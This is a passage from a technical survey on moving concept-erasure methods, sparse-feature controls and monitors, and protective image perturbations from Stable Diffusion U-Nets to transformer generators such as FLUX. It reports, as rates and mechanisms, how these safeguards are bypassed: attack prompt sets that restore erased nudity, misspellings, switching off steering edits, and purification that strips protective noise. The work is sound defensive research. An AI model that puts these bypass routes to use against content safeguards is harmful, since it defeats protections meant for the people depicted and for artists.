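I = TopK( Σ_m a_m / ‖a_m‖ )

Typical activation sizes in the four models differ by up to three orders of magnitude, so dividing by the length of each list stops the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice of features. The other half of the time, the features are chosen using only one randomly picked model. Training also rewards each model's code for reconstructing the other models' activations.

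When each model selected features alone, the joint dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. On average, all four models chose 59 of the same 128 features for a given token. Training directly encourages this agreement but does not use verbal descriptions of the features, so the descriptions provide a more independent test. Shared descriptions that were clear in at least one model were generally accurate in the others too, but only 17% of the features tested had such a description.

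The models were less similar in what their features do. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature detects a pattern in the input and how clearly it affects the output. Between models, these scores correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48. Steering with the same feature moved all the models towards the same concept in their examples, but features that detected single tokens did not steer the models at all.

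They could also add a new model without changing the meaning of the existing features. One was Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text. After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, its explained variance was 97% of what a separate dictionary of its own achieved. This is less surprising given that the new model gets a full-size encoder and decoder, trained to reproduce the selections of the original four models. Like a successful probe, the result shows that the information is present, but not that the new model uses it in the same way.

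### What carries over to image generators

The comparison of Pythia and Mamba suggests that if a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had the same training images, VAE, conditioning and target, their dictionaries should keep most of the similarity found between two dictionaries for one network. Much of the drop in similarity should also appear between two U-Nets trained from different seeds. Comparisons of outputs also support this expectation, since U-Nets and DiTs trained on the same faces generated similar pictures from the same noise.

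This does not extend to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1, which differ in nearly all those respects. Llama and Qwen also differ in their training, but both at least process the same sentences and predict the next token.

Even in a controlled experiment, there is little reason to expect image generators to reach an average correlation near 0.68. Both language models receive a comma as the same discrete token, so a comma feature needs to do little more than copy its input. An image patch has no such token, and noise changes it every time. If exactly a quarter of Pythia's features had partners with a correlation of 0.95, the rest would average about 0.59. Image generators may have few matches that close, which would lower both their average correlation and the seed baseline.

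The finding that simple features match best is more likely to carry over to diffusion models, because it agrees with what Olah and colleagues saw in image classifiers. Features for edges, colours and common textures should match better between a U-Net and a transformer than features for Samoyeds. A low correlation between two Samoyed features would be hard to interpret, though, because one might respond most to Samoyed faces and the other to whole Samoyeds.

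These language experiments have no equivalent of noise levels, because a language model processes each piece of text only once. A U-Net might represent the breed clearly at a higher noise level than a transformer does, so comparing the two models at one level could miss that both represent it.

The language results also give little guidance about which layers to compare. Pythia features usually had their best matches at about the same relative depth in Mamba, but both of these models keep one vector of constant width for every token, which a U-Net does not. In the probe experiments, the middle of the DiT corresponded better to a block on the U-Net's up path than to its bottleneck.

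Language models also have no separate text encoder. If two image generators use different text encoders, their image features might match even though the prompt reaches those features in different ways. This difference could determine whether suppressing a feature for a painting style removes the style, but an experiment on image features alone would not detect it.

The Llama and Qwen result is a good reason to try translating a steering vector from a U-Net to a diffusion transformer, but not to expect the translated vector to edit images reliably. Researchers working with images would also have to choose the noise levels and positions at which to add the vector. If they use classifier-free guidance, they would have to choose which of its two runs to change.

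## Moving concept erasure from U-Nets to transformers

Concept erasure changes a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, an artist's style or a cartoon character. Researchers developed the standard methods on Stable Diffusion's U-Nets and have since tried many of them on FLUX.1. Lei and Yao suppressed nudity in SDXL through sparse features, but most methods change the denoiser's weights, the text encoder or the attention values directly.

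A method can carry over to a new model in three ways:

1. Reuse: the finished tool works on the new model without any change.
2. Rerun: the same method works once researchers have trained or computed it again on the new model.
3. Redesign: the new model needs a different method.

If an erasure tool made for a U-Net also worked unchanged on a transformer, that would show that the two models have something in common where the tool acts. Successfully rerunning the erasure method on the transformer shows less, because it only requires the transformer to have parts of the same general kind.

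### ESD and the switch from noise to velocity

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes the denoiser and uses a frozen copy of the original as a reference. Let ε(c) be the frozen model's noise prediction for a prompt that names the concept, and ε(∅) its prediction for an empty prompt. Given the concept prompt, the fine-tuned model learns to predict

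ε(∅) − η · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

where η sets the strength. This is guidance in reverse. Suppose one number in the prediction is 1.0 for the empty prompt and 1.5 for "Samoyed". With η = 2, the target is 1.0 − 2 · 0.5 = 0, so a request for a Samoyed now steers the picture away from Samoyeds.

Papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether ESD works on FLUX.1. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes ESD as incompatible with its FLUX experiments because ESD uses predicted noise, while FLUX predicts velocity. However, *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang et al., 2026) ran ESD on FLUX.1 Dev, and *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2026) ran it on FLUX.1 Schnell.

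Both positions are defensible, since the original version of ESD does not fit FLUX but a small change makes it fit. Fan and colleagues replaced each noise prediction with a velocity prediction and minimised

‖v_new(c) − [v(∅) − η · (v(c) − v(∅))]‖²

On FLUX's straight path, this is almost the same as the original ESD objective. Because ε = x_t + (1 − t)·v, converting the velocity target into noise gives exactly the original target. The squared error changes only by a factor of (1 − t)², which affects how much each noise level counts in training.

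Researchers also have to decide which weights to train. The ESD-x version trains the U-Net's cross-attention layers, and the ESD-u version trains the remaining layers. FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers, so researchers porting the method to it have to choose other layers. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) adopts the choice of layers from EraseAnything, the predecessor of Fan and colleagues' method.

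ESD on FLUX is therefore a rerun of the same method, but its effect is fairly weak. In Lee and colleagues' tests on the I2P prompts that Lei and Yao also used, ESD cut the share of pictures with nudity from 17.80% to 3.78% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 4.49% to 2.93% on FLUX.1. Fan and colleagues counted exposed body parts instead. Of 605 detections on FLUX, 506 remained after ESD-x and 312 after ESD-u, so the choice of layers evidently matters a good deal.

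### UCE and the same algebra in a new place

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) requires no training. In a U-Net's cross-attention, a matrix W_0 turns each text vector into a key or a value. UCE replaces it with a matrix W that treats the vector c_i of an unwanted concept as if it were a harmless anchor, c_i*. For "Samoyed", the anchor might be "dog". UCE also tries to leave a list of other concepts, c_j, where they were. As Zhang and colleagues write it, the method minimises

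Σ_i ‖W c_i − W_0 c_i*‖² + Σ_j ‖W c_j − W_0 c_j‖²

which has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_i W_0 c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_j W_0 c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

For example, let the text vectors be (1, 0) for "Samoyed", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0.6, 0.8) for "husky", and let W_0 leave every vector unchanged. Researchers want to turn "Samoyed" into "dog" while preserving "dog" and "husky". The formula moves "Samoyed" 82% of the way to "dog". It also shifts "husky" by 30% of that distance in the same direction, and "dog" by 24% in the opposite direction. The method finds the best compromise across all three concepts, so it may not fully protect any one of them.

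The formula requires only that the matrix receive fixed text vectors, so it does not depend on convolutions. Every cross-attention layer in a U-Net receives such vectors, but FLUX.1's text tokens change from block to block, so researchers apply the formula where the text enters the model. A transformer with ordinary cross-attention, such as PixArt-α, should not need this change.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Double Projections, also requires that ΔW·C = 0, where ΔW is the change to the matrix and the columns of C are the vectors of the preserved concepts. Those vectors then give exactly the same result as before. This requires spare dimensions. In the example above, "dog" and "husky" span the whole plane, so no edit would be possible, but the text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions.

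The team erased ten ImageNet classes one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, using the same image classifier to judge the results:

| Average over ten classes | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| Erased class recognised, before | 85.9% | 90.6% |
| After UCE | 7.8% | 23.9% |
| After Double Projections | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy lost on other classes, UCE | 6.7 points | 2.2 points |
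| Accuracy lost on other classes, Double Projections | 2.4 points | 0.6 points |

On FLUX, UCE failed mainly on a few classes. The classifier still recognised golf balls in 76% of pictures, gas pumps in 73% and churches in 63%. Golf balls also remained in 56% of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang and colleagues traced that failure to UCE's code, which edits only the last word of a phrase. Changing "golf ball" to "golf sphere", for example, still tends to produce golf balls.

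Both methods disturbed other classes less on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but this may be because the team edited a different part of the model rather than because of the architecture. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 they edited attention matrices, while on FLUX they edited the text encoder's embedding layers, before the encoder adds position codes and mixes the words. They expected editing at this early stage to be enough to reduce side effects. The FLUX edit also doesn't change the image transformer's weights, so we can learn little about the transformer's visual features from its success.

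Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, rotate the matrix instead of adding a correction to it:

W = P·W_0, with PᵀP = I

The method uses a rotation because of a small experiment on the concept "cat". Halving the weights barely changed the cats, rotating the whole matrix changed what the picture showed, and rotating each column separately ruined the image. A single rotation preserves the length of every column and the angles between columns. A standard matrix decomposition gives the best rotation P directly, so this method needs no training either.

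Sun and colleagues rotated the cross-attention key matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but on FLUX.1 Dev they followed UCE's published code and edited embedding layers of the transformer. Their method cut the rate of sexual content on I2P prompts from 52% to 11% on the U-Net, and from 44% to 23% on FLUX. After UCE, the rates were 24% and 30%. The match between ordinary captions and pictures hardly changed on either model. UCE, Double Projections and this rotation each keep the same algebra when moved to a transformer, but researchers have to find a new place to apply it and compute the edit again.

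### Removing a concept from attention values

Another approach leaves all the weights alone and changes the attention values while the picture forms. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, compute a direction u for the unwanted concept and remove that direction from each text token's value vector v:

v_new = v − δ · (u·v / u·u) · u

If v = (3, 4), u = (1, 0) and δ = 1, the result is (0, 4). The factor δ grows with the similarity between v and u, so unrelated words change little. Each layer has its own similarity threshold.

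Zhou and colleagues chose to edit value vectors because of a test on FLUX with prompts for a cat and a dog. Swapping the values between the prompts changed the animal, while swapping the keys had little effect. In a U-Net, they edit the values in cross-attention. In FLUX, they edit only the text tokens' values, and only in the double-stream blocks during the first six of 30 denoising steps.

These limits protect the rest of the picture. When the team erased Snoopy from FLUX by editing the text tokens' values, pictures of dogs had an FID of 9.25. Editing the image tokens' values instead raised the FID to 161.63 and often ruined the pictures. An edit that works on text tokens does not necessarily work on image tokens in the same attention layer.

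Changing the text encoder also caused difficulties. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so later tokens accumulate information from earlier ones. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, setting the values of the content words to zero removed Snoopy, while doing the same to the end-of-text tokens worked better against nudity. In T5, which FLUX uses, every token can draw on all the others, and neither edit worked reliably. Zhou and colleagues therefore average all of T5's meaningful tokens to find u. Uni-AdaVD still performs the same projection on both designs, but the directions and thresholds have to be adapted to each model.

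### One concept and one detector on both designs

Zhou and colleagues also provide the broadest direct comparison. They used eight methods to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, then tested both with I2P prompts and the NudeNet detector at the same threshold. They measured preservation on ordinary captions from the COCO photograph collection. A lower FID means the pictures stayed closer to those of the original model.

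| Method | Type | Detections left, SD 1.4 (406 before) | Detections left, FLUX (460 before) | FID, SD 1.4 | FID, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 83 | 375 | 17.7 | 31.1 |
| CA | Fine-tuning | 269 | 371 | 17.2 | 21.5 |
| SPM | Fine-tuned adapters | 123 | 328 | 20.0 | 24.4 |
| UCE | Direct weight edit | 56 | 162 | 17.6 | 27.0 |
| RECE | Direct weight edit | 39 | 154 | 21.3 | 28.3 |
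| SAFREE | Change during generation | 58 | 166 | 21.1 | 29.4 |
| AdaVD | Change during generation | 95 | 291 | 11.1 | 28.4 |
| Uni-AdaVD | Change during generation | 26 | 146 | 17.2 | 24.2 |

All eight are reruns, and all removed a smaller share of the nudity on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Uni-AdaVD removed 94% of detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 68% on FLUX, while ESD removed 80% and 18%. The totals are smaller than the sums of the counts for individual body parts, so they are probably counts of pictures with at least one detection. Uni-AdaVD also reduced violence less on FLUX, where the rate of violent pictures fell from 23.8% to 12.0%, compared with 38.2% to 4.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

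The transformer architecture alone probably doesn't explain the low scores on FLUX, because AdaVD worked well on another transformer, Stable Diffusion 3. It removed 79% of detections there, compared with 77% on the U-Net and 37% on FLUX, while ESD removed 45% on Stable Diffusion 3. The three models also differ in size, training data and text encoders. Some of the low scores on FLUX may reflect how researchers ported the methods, since Fan and colleagues' version of ESD-u removed 48% of detections on that model.

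### A redesign for flow transformers

Fan and colleagues argue that rerunning the old methods is not enough. Setting the unwanted word's column in the attention map to zero, a simple approach, erased "soccer", but the misspelling "soccerrs" brought the concept back. T5 also makes it harder to choose which concepts to protect, because its vectors for single words don't capture meaning well. The three words closest to "nude" in T5's vocabulary were "lean", "deer" and "girl".

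Their method, EraseAnything++, keeps the velocity version of ESD's loss and adds several parts:

- A penalty reduces attention to the unwanted word. The training prompts have their words shuffled so that the model cannot simply learn the word's position.
- A preservation loss keeps the velocity predictions for unrelated prompts close to the original ones.
- A contrastive loss is meant to make the model treat the unwanted word like unrelated concepts and unlike its synonyms. GPT-4o proposes the unrelated concepts, which avoids relying on T5's similarities.

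Erasing and preserving can pull the weights in opposite directions. Let g_e and g_p be the gradients of the erasure and preservation losses. The method follows g_e unless this would increase the preservation loss by more than a tolerance τ allows. In that case it follows

g_e + λ·g_p, with λ = (−g_p·g_e − τ) / ‖g_p‖²

For g_e = (1, 0), g_p = (−0.6, 0.8) and τ = 0.1, λ is 0.5 and the combined direction is (0.7, 0.4). Training in this direction still mostly erases the concept, but the harm to preservation stays at the limit τ. To save computation, Fan and colleagues estimate λ from changes in the preservation loss. They train only small additions to the layers that turn text tokens into queries and keys in FLUX's double-stream blocks.

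On 4,703 I2P prompts, EraseAnything++ reduced NudeNet's detections on FLUX.1 Dev from 605 to 182. UCE reduced them to 173 but did more damage to ordinary pictures. Their FID rose from 21.32 to 30.71 with UCE and to 21.67 with EraseAnything++.

Zhou and colleagues' results make the case for a redesign less clear. In their tests, the original EraseAnything left 126 of 460 detections, fewer than Uni-AdaVD's 146, but had a worse FID (30.6 against 24.2). They measured FID against the original model's pictures, while Fan and colleagues appear to have used real photographs, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers' figures. On this evidence, a redesign can improve erasure on FLUX, but a well-adapted U-Net method comes close.

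The redesigned method also remains vulnerable. Prompts from the ReFlux attack recovered the erased concept 86.24% of the time with EraseAnything++, the same rate as with ESD-x. A low detection rate on ordinary prompts therefore does not prove that the concept is gone from the model.

### Reusing an edited text encoder

Lee and colleagues' method, HiRM, is the only one here that achieves reuse. It edits CLIP's text encoder and leaves the denoiser alone. For prompts that contain the unwanted concept, training minimises

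(1/T) · Σ_t ‖h_t − s·r_t‖²

where h_t is the encoder's final output for token t, r_t is a random direction of length 1, s sets the strength and T is the number of tokens. Only the encoder's first block changes. Lee and colleagues chose this block because earlier work had traced visual attributes to it, but they apply the loss to the last block, where the meaning of the whole phrase comes together.

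The encoder was trained once, then put into FLUX.1 Dev without further training. The table shows how often NudeNet found nudity. Ring-A-Bell and MMA are sets of attack prompts designed to make a model generate nudity again after the concept has been erased.

| Prompts | SD 1.4 before | SD 1.4 after | FLUX before | FLUX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.80% | 0.96% | 4.49% | 3.23% |
| Ring-A-Bell, three sets | 89–96% | 0–2% | 87–88% | 38–44% |
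| MMA | 67.90% | 8.00% | 25.40% | 9.70% |

On FLUX, the swap did not change how well pictures matched ordinary captions, with a CLIP score of 0.308 before and after. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score fell from 0.315 to 0.304.

This is reuse across architectures, but it does not show that the U-Net and the transformer have the same visual features. Both models contain a copy of the same text encoder, and the edit changes that encoder's output while leaving the denoisers unchanged. The edit would work on any denoiser that depends on CLIP's text encoder, however that denoiser represents bodies internally. DeepFloyd IF is also a U-Net, but it cannot use the edited encoder because it takes its text from T5 alone.

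Sharing the encoder is not sufficient either. Lee and colleagues also transferred Diff-QuickFix, an older edit of the same encoder. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 it had reduced nudity on I2P prompts to 2.02%, but on FLUX it only reduced the rate from 4.49% to 4.44%.

The second text encoder, T5, probably explains much of HiRM's weaker result on FLUX. HiRM leaves T5 unchanged, and all of FLUX.1's text tokens come from it, so a prompt that mentions a naked person still reaches the transformer in full.

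The results fit this explanation. The swap removed between 49% and 62% of the nudity that the attack prompts had produced, but only 28% of the nudity from I2P prompts. Attackers find prompts like those in Ring-A-Bell by searching with a text encoder's embeddings, and Stable Diffusion's encoder is CLIP. Such prompts may therefore depend on CLIP more than ordinary English does.

Combining HiRM with edits to the transformer also helped. On one Ring-A-Bell set, adding HiRM's edited CLIP encoder reduced the attack success rate from 41.05% to 12.63% for ESD and from 29.47% to 3.16% for EraseAnything. ESD and EraseAnything change how the transformer responds to prompts, including the T5 part, so each kind of edit may block a route to the concept that the other leaves open.

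Lee and colleagues did not test the two routes separately, but a simple experiment could do so. Researchers could install the edited CLIP encoder in FLUX.1 and give T5 an empty prompt. Suppose the remaining nudity disappeared, but the original CLIP encoder still produced some when T5 had an empty prompt. That would suggest that the nudity HiRM fails to remove comes through T5. Erasing a concept completely through FLUX.1's text encoders would then require editing both, and the T5 edit could not come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has no T5.

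## Moving feature-based controls and monitors

Most of the erasure methods tried on both U-Nets and transformers change how the prompt reaches the denoiser. Feature-based tools work on the denoiser's activations instead. A control changes a feature during generation, and a monitor uses the feature to flag a concept. Both depend on how the network represents the concept, so they should be harder to move from a U-Net to a transformer than those erasure methods.

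### SAeUron: one dictionary for every denoising step

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used sparse autoencoders to remove styles and objects from a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 kinds of object. They switched off cross-attention blocks one at a time and found that one block on the up path mattered most for objects and the next block mattered most for style. They trained a dictionary of 20,480 features on each of these two blocks, with an average of 32 features active per image position. Each dictionary covers all 50 denoising steps.

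To find the features for a concept, SAeUron scores each feature by its share of all activation on pictures with the concept minus its share on pictures without it, much as Surkov and colleagues did in RIEBench. It calculates the score separately at every denoising step. A dog feature that supplies 3% of all activation on dog pictures and 0.1% on the rest scores 0.029. A feature for soft shadows that supplies 3% on both sets of pictures gets a score of 0. SAeUron selects only the highest-scoring features, one per step for a style and about two for an object.

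During generation, the tool replaces the activation f of each selected feature with

γ · μ_i(t, c) · f, where γ is negative

Here μ_i(t, c) is the average activation of feature i at step t on pictures of the concept c. The tool makes this change only where f is above the feature's usual average. For dogs, Cywiński and Deja set γ to −15. If μ_i is 0.5 and f is 2, the new value is −15, so the edit pushes the picture away from dogs rather than just removing the dog feature. The tool also adds back what the dictionary did not reconstruct, which protects the rest of the picture.

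The table compares SAeUron with two methods already described and with SalUn, which fine-tunes selected weights. "Removed" is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognises the target. The other columns give the classifier's accuracy on everything the method should have preserved.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
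|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

SAeUron had the best overall result on styles, but SalUn did better on objects. Prompts optimised to bring a style back had little effect on SAeUron. The same attack seemed to succeed often against object removal, but the pictures' CLIP similarity to the object's name barely rose, from 0.233 to 0.240. Cywiński and Deja explain that once the object is gone, the classifier's answer is largely random. The attack gets 40 tries, and random guesses among 20 objects would hit the target at least once about 87% of the time.

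The dictionary's training data included all the benchmark's styles. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the styles, it removed 99.8% of those styles but only 51.0% of the others. A dictionary trained for one list of unwanted concepts may therefore need retraining when the list grows, even if the model stays the same.

### What ties the tool to its model

Several parts of SAeUron fit only the model it came from:

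- The encoder takes vectors of 1,280 numbers, while FLUX.1's tokens have 3,072.
- The feature directions belong to one block of one network, and FLUX.1 has no up path on which to look for the equivalent block.
- The scores and average activations are specific to each step of one noise schedule.
- The feature numbers are arbitrary, so a list such as "suppress feature 412" is useless with any other dictionary.

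The first of these causes an obvious error, but moving the dictionary to SDXL could fail silently, because several SDXL blocks also have a width of 1,280. The encoder would run and output active features, but they would have no reliable meaning.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, applied a version of SAeUron's score to SDXL Turbo, another U-Net, using dictionaries that Surkov and colleagues had already trained. The most useful block was the last one on the down path, whereas SAeUron edits the up path. Baker also had to retrain the benchmark's classifiers, because the published ones did not reliably distinguish styles in SDXL Turbo's images.

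SAeUron tries different settings for objects and checks the generated pictures. ESSI's search needs no new pictures and takes about 2,000 to 9,000 times less computation than some of the alternatives. ESSI outlines the object in each picture, then looks for the smallest set of features that separates positions inside the outline from those outside it. It increases the strength of the edit until a second probe, on the original activations, recognises the object at no more than 5% of the positions where it did before. But Baker warns that later blocks and the prompt can restore the concept, so the finished pictures still need testing.

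SAeUron, ESSI and the dictionary that Lei and Yao used against nudity all edit U-Nets, while the dictionaries in *D-Scope* steer transformers. The tools also target different concepts and were evaluated with different tests, so their scores do not show whether sparse-feature erasure works equally well on both designs.

### Steering the text tokens of FLUX

In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) suppress concepts in transformers without a dictionary. They run FLUX.1 on pairs of prompts such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity", and average the difference between the two sets of activations. This gives a steering vector for each text token in each of the 19 double-stream blocks. During generation, they subtract a multiple of each vector.

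An earlier method, CASteer, adds such vectors to the outputs of cross-attention layers. FLUX.1 has no such layers, so Konovalova and colleagues correct the running total after each block rather than the update that the block adds. Suppose that, with the concept, one number in a text token enters a block as 5 and the block adds 2, for a total of 7. Without the concept, the number enters as 1 and the block adds 1, for a total of 2. Correcting only the update gives 5 + 1 = 6, which is still close to the total with the concept, while correcting the total gives 2, the value without it.

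The strength of the edit grows with the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the concept, up to a limit, and with the confidence of a small classifier that reads the text tokens. The edit therefore has little effect on unrelated prompts.

On I2P, SHIFT reduced NudeNet detections on FLUX.1 Schnell from 612 to 105, while the best of the other methods left 342. The average quality of ordinary pictures hardly changed. The same vectors also reduced detections from 605 to 156 on FLUX.1 Dev, a close relative of the distilled Schnell model. Vectors computed on Dev itself left 152. The two models' nudity directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for directions of different concepts.

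With new vectors, the same method reduced detections from 267 to 29 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, another transformer with joint attention. The team did not test a U-Net, where the text vectors do not change from block to block and there is no equivalent place to apply the edit. SHIFT therefore kept CASteer's idea of a steering vector but had to change where it acts.

SHIFT's main weakness is that it changes more than its target. When used at the highest strength to remove glasses, hats and smiles, it considerably changed the areas around them, and the target still appeared in about half of the pictures. The concept also remains in the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model themselves can switch the edit off.

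### Detecting a concept without editing it

A feature may be good enough for a monitor but not for a control. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that sparse features reliably detect and locate objects, but that editing the features often causes severe artefacts because it produces activations outside the normal range. The value of −15 in the dog example could also produce such activations, since an active feature normally has a positive value. The researchers got cleaner results by using the features only for detection and then replacing the activations.

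SAeUron's features also work well as detectors. With about two features per object, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier recognised the object accurately at most denoising steps. SHIFT's classifiers use the text tokens. At the first step, they ranked a prompt with the concept above one without it about 95% of the time. But every prompt with the concept in that test ended with the concept's name, so the classifiers may partly have learned to detect the added words.

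*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) reuses dictionaries trained on an original model to monitor versions of it that have undergone erasure, checking whether the erased concept's features still respond. This reuse makes sense because the edited model starts from the original's weights. A transformer does not start from a U-Net's weights, so its monitor needs new training.

A detector that runs on finished pictures, such as NudeNet, avoids the problem. It can be used with any generator, although Baker's experience with the style classifiers suggests checking its accuracy on each one. It cannot detect a concept that the generator represents internally but has not yet put in a picture.

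### Carrying adapters between related models

Developers often store a change made by fine-tuning as a LoRA adapter, a low-rank matrix ΔW = BA added to one of the model's weight matrices. If an erasure tool were stored this way, moving it would mean moving the adapter.

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, designed an adapter that can move without retraining. Any weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are directions and Σ holds a strength for each pair of directions. LoRA-X changes only the 320 largest strengths. To move the change ΔW_s to a target model with directions U_t and V_t, it computes

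ΔW_t = U_t U_tᵀ · ΔW_s · V_t V_tᵀ

which keeps the part of the change that lies within the target's own directions. Simply copying the new strengths onto the target's directions failed badly, with a picture-quality score of 0.124 instead of 0.307. The fifth direction in one model need not match the fifth in another.

A follow-up paper, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025), introduced ProLoRA, which moves ordinary LoRA adapters between models. It also transfers the part of the adapter's change that lies outside the source matrix's directions. Moving an adapter from SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller distilled version, took 271 seconds. For an origami style, the moved adapter's results were at a distance of 0.025 from those of an adapter trained on SSD-1B, compared with 0.239 without any adapter.

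The models have to be close relatives. Both methods transfer only between layers whose directions are similar, measured for n directions by

‖U_sᵀ U_t‖² / n

This score is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space. ProLoRA requires at least 0.8. For comparison, 320 random directions in each of two unrelated 1,280-dimensional layers would score about 0.25. The estimated cost of transfer was low between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its fine-tuned or pruned versions, and within the SDXL family. It was higher between the two families, and Farhadzadeh and colleagues call transfer between different architecture families a challenge for future work.

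All the image generators in both papers are U-Nets, so neither method has transferred an adapter to a transformer. An older method, X-Adapter, connects Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL, but it needs specially trained modules and must run both models. Generation took 17.1 seconds with X-Adapter and 3.7 seconds with LoRA-X.

The adapters in these tests added styles or subjects, or made sampling faster. An adapter that removes a concept would need stricter testing. A slightly weakened origami style may still be useful, but an erasure adapter is a poor safeguard if the concept still appears in one in ten images.

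### Protective changes to photographs

Some safety tools change the pictures instead of the model. They add faint noise to photographs of a person, or to an artist's paintings, so that a generator fine-tuned on them produces poor imitations. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, computed this noise with Stable Diffusion 1.5 by repeating the step

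x ← x + α · sign(∇_x L)

where L is the denoiser's training loss and α is a small step size. Each step makes the picture harder to learn from. No colour value may change by more than 4 out of 255. Between steps they also trained the U-Net's bottleneck, because they expected its features to carry the meaning of the picture.

The protection carried over well between versions of Stable Diffusion, as measured by a score that rises as the imitations get worse. Noise made with version 1.5 raised the score from 21.3 to 29.1 on version 1.5 itself, and from 19.2 to 30.6 on version 2.1. In a preliminary test on Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer, the same noise visibly damaged faces and paintings, but the researchers gave no score and called the results "not yet conclusive".

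This may not be evidence that the U-Net and the transformer share features for faces, because the noise has to pass through the VAE's encoder before it reaches the denoiser, and the encoder may be the vulnerable part. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale by adding adversarial noise directly to the latents, which bypasses the encoder. The attack lost much of its effect, and they describe the U-Net itself as extremely robust.

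Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 have compatible VAEs, so a weakness in the encoder could explain the transfer between them. Stable Diffusion 3 has a different VAE with 16 channels, but two encoders trained for the same job could still have similar weaknesses. Researchers could test whether the encoder is responsible by using the DiT of Peebles and Xie, which shares Stable Diffusion's VAE. They would add noise to the latents, chosen to raise the U-Net's loss, and check whether it also raised the DiT's loss more than random noise of the same size. If it did, a weakness in the encoder could not explain that transfer, because the noise is added after encoding.

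The protection can also fail on the model it was made for. According to Yang, Cao and colleagues, an attacker can remove existing protections by adding ordinary noise to the photograph and then using a diffusion model to clean it.

### Porting a tool from SDXL to FLUX

Suppose a company has a SAeUron-style tool that stops SDXL from drawing Snoopy and wants the same protection for FLUX.1 Dev. It could proceed in four steps.

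1. List the components that the two models share:

| Component | SDXL | FLUX.1 Dev | What it means for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoders | Two from CLIP | One from CLIP, and T5 | An edit to a shared CLIP encoder may carry over, but T5 can still deliver the concept |
| VAE | 4 channels | 16 channels | Tools that read latents need retraining |
| Width of activations | 1,280 in the blocks used | 3,072 | The dictionary cannot run |
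| Route of the prompt | Cross-attention | Joint attention | The edit needs a new location |
| Prediction | Noise | Velocity | Match noise levels, not step numbers |

2. Try reuse where the table allows it. The test prompts and any detector for finished pictures can carry over. So can a check that compares the prompt with "Snoopy" in CLIP's embedding space, though the threshold may change, since even SHIFT needed different limits for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. If a suitable dictionary already exists for FLUX.1 Schnell, it is worth trying on Dev.

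3. Rerun the rest. This means comparing several blocks, collecting activations from both image and text tokens, training a dictionary and selecting the Snoopy features afresh. The company should also compute a SHIFT vector, which takes minutes. If the dictionary does no better than the vector, the extra work has little practical benefit.

4. Test the finished pictures against criteria fixed in advance. The thresholds below are only examples. SHIFT's results on FLUX.1 Schnell give an idea of what is achievable, with CLIP scores measuring how well the pictures match the name of the character or object.

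| Test | Possible pass criterion | SHIFT's result |
|---|---|---|
| Target removal: 80 prompts naming Snoopy, 9 seeds each | Snoopy in under 2% of pictures | CLIP score fell from 28.0 to 14.4 |
| Side effects: the same prompts with Mickey, SpongeBob, Pikachu or a dog | No CLIP score falls by more than 1 point | Largest fall was 1.3, for Mickey |
| Rare phrasings: "Charlie Brown's dog" and similar | Snoopy in under 5% of pictures | CLIP scores fell from 22–25 to 14–17 |
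| Drift: decode the predicted picture at several steps | Snoopy does not return later in denoising | Not reported |

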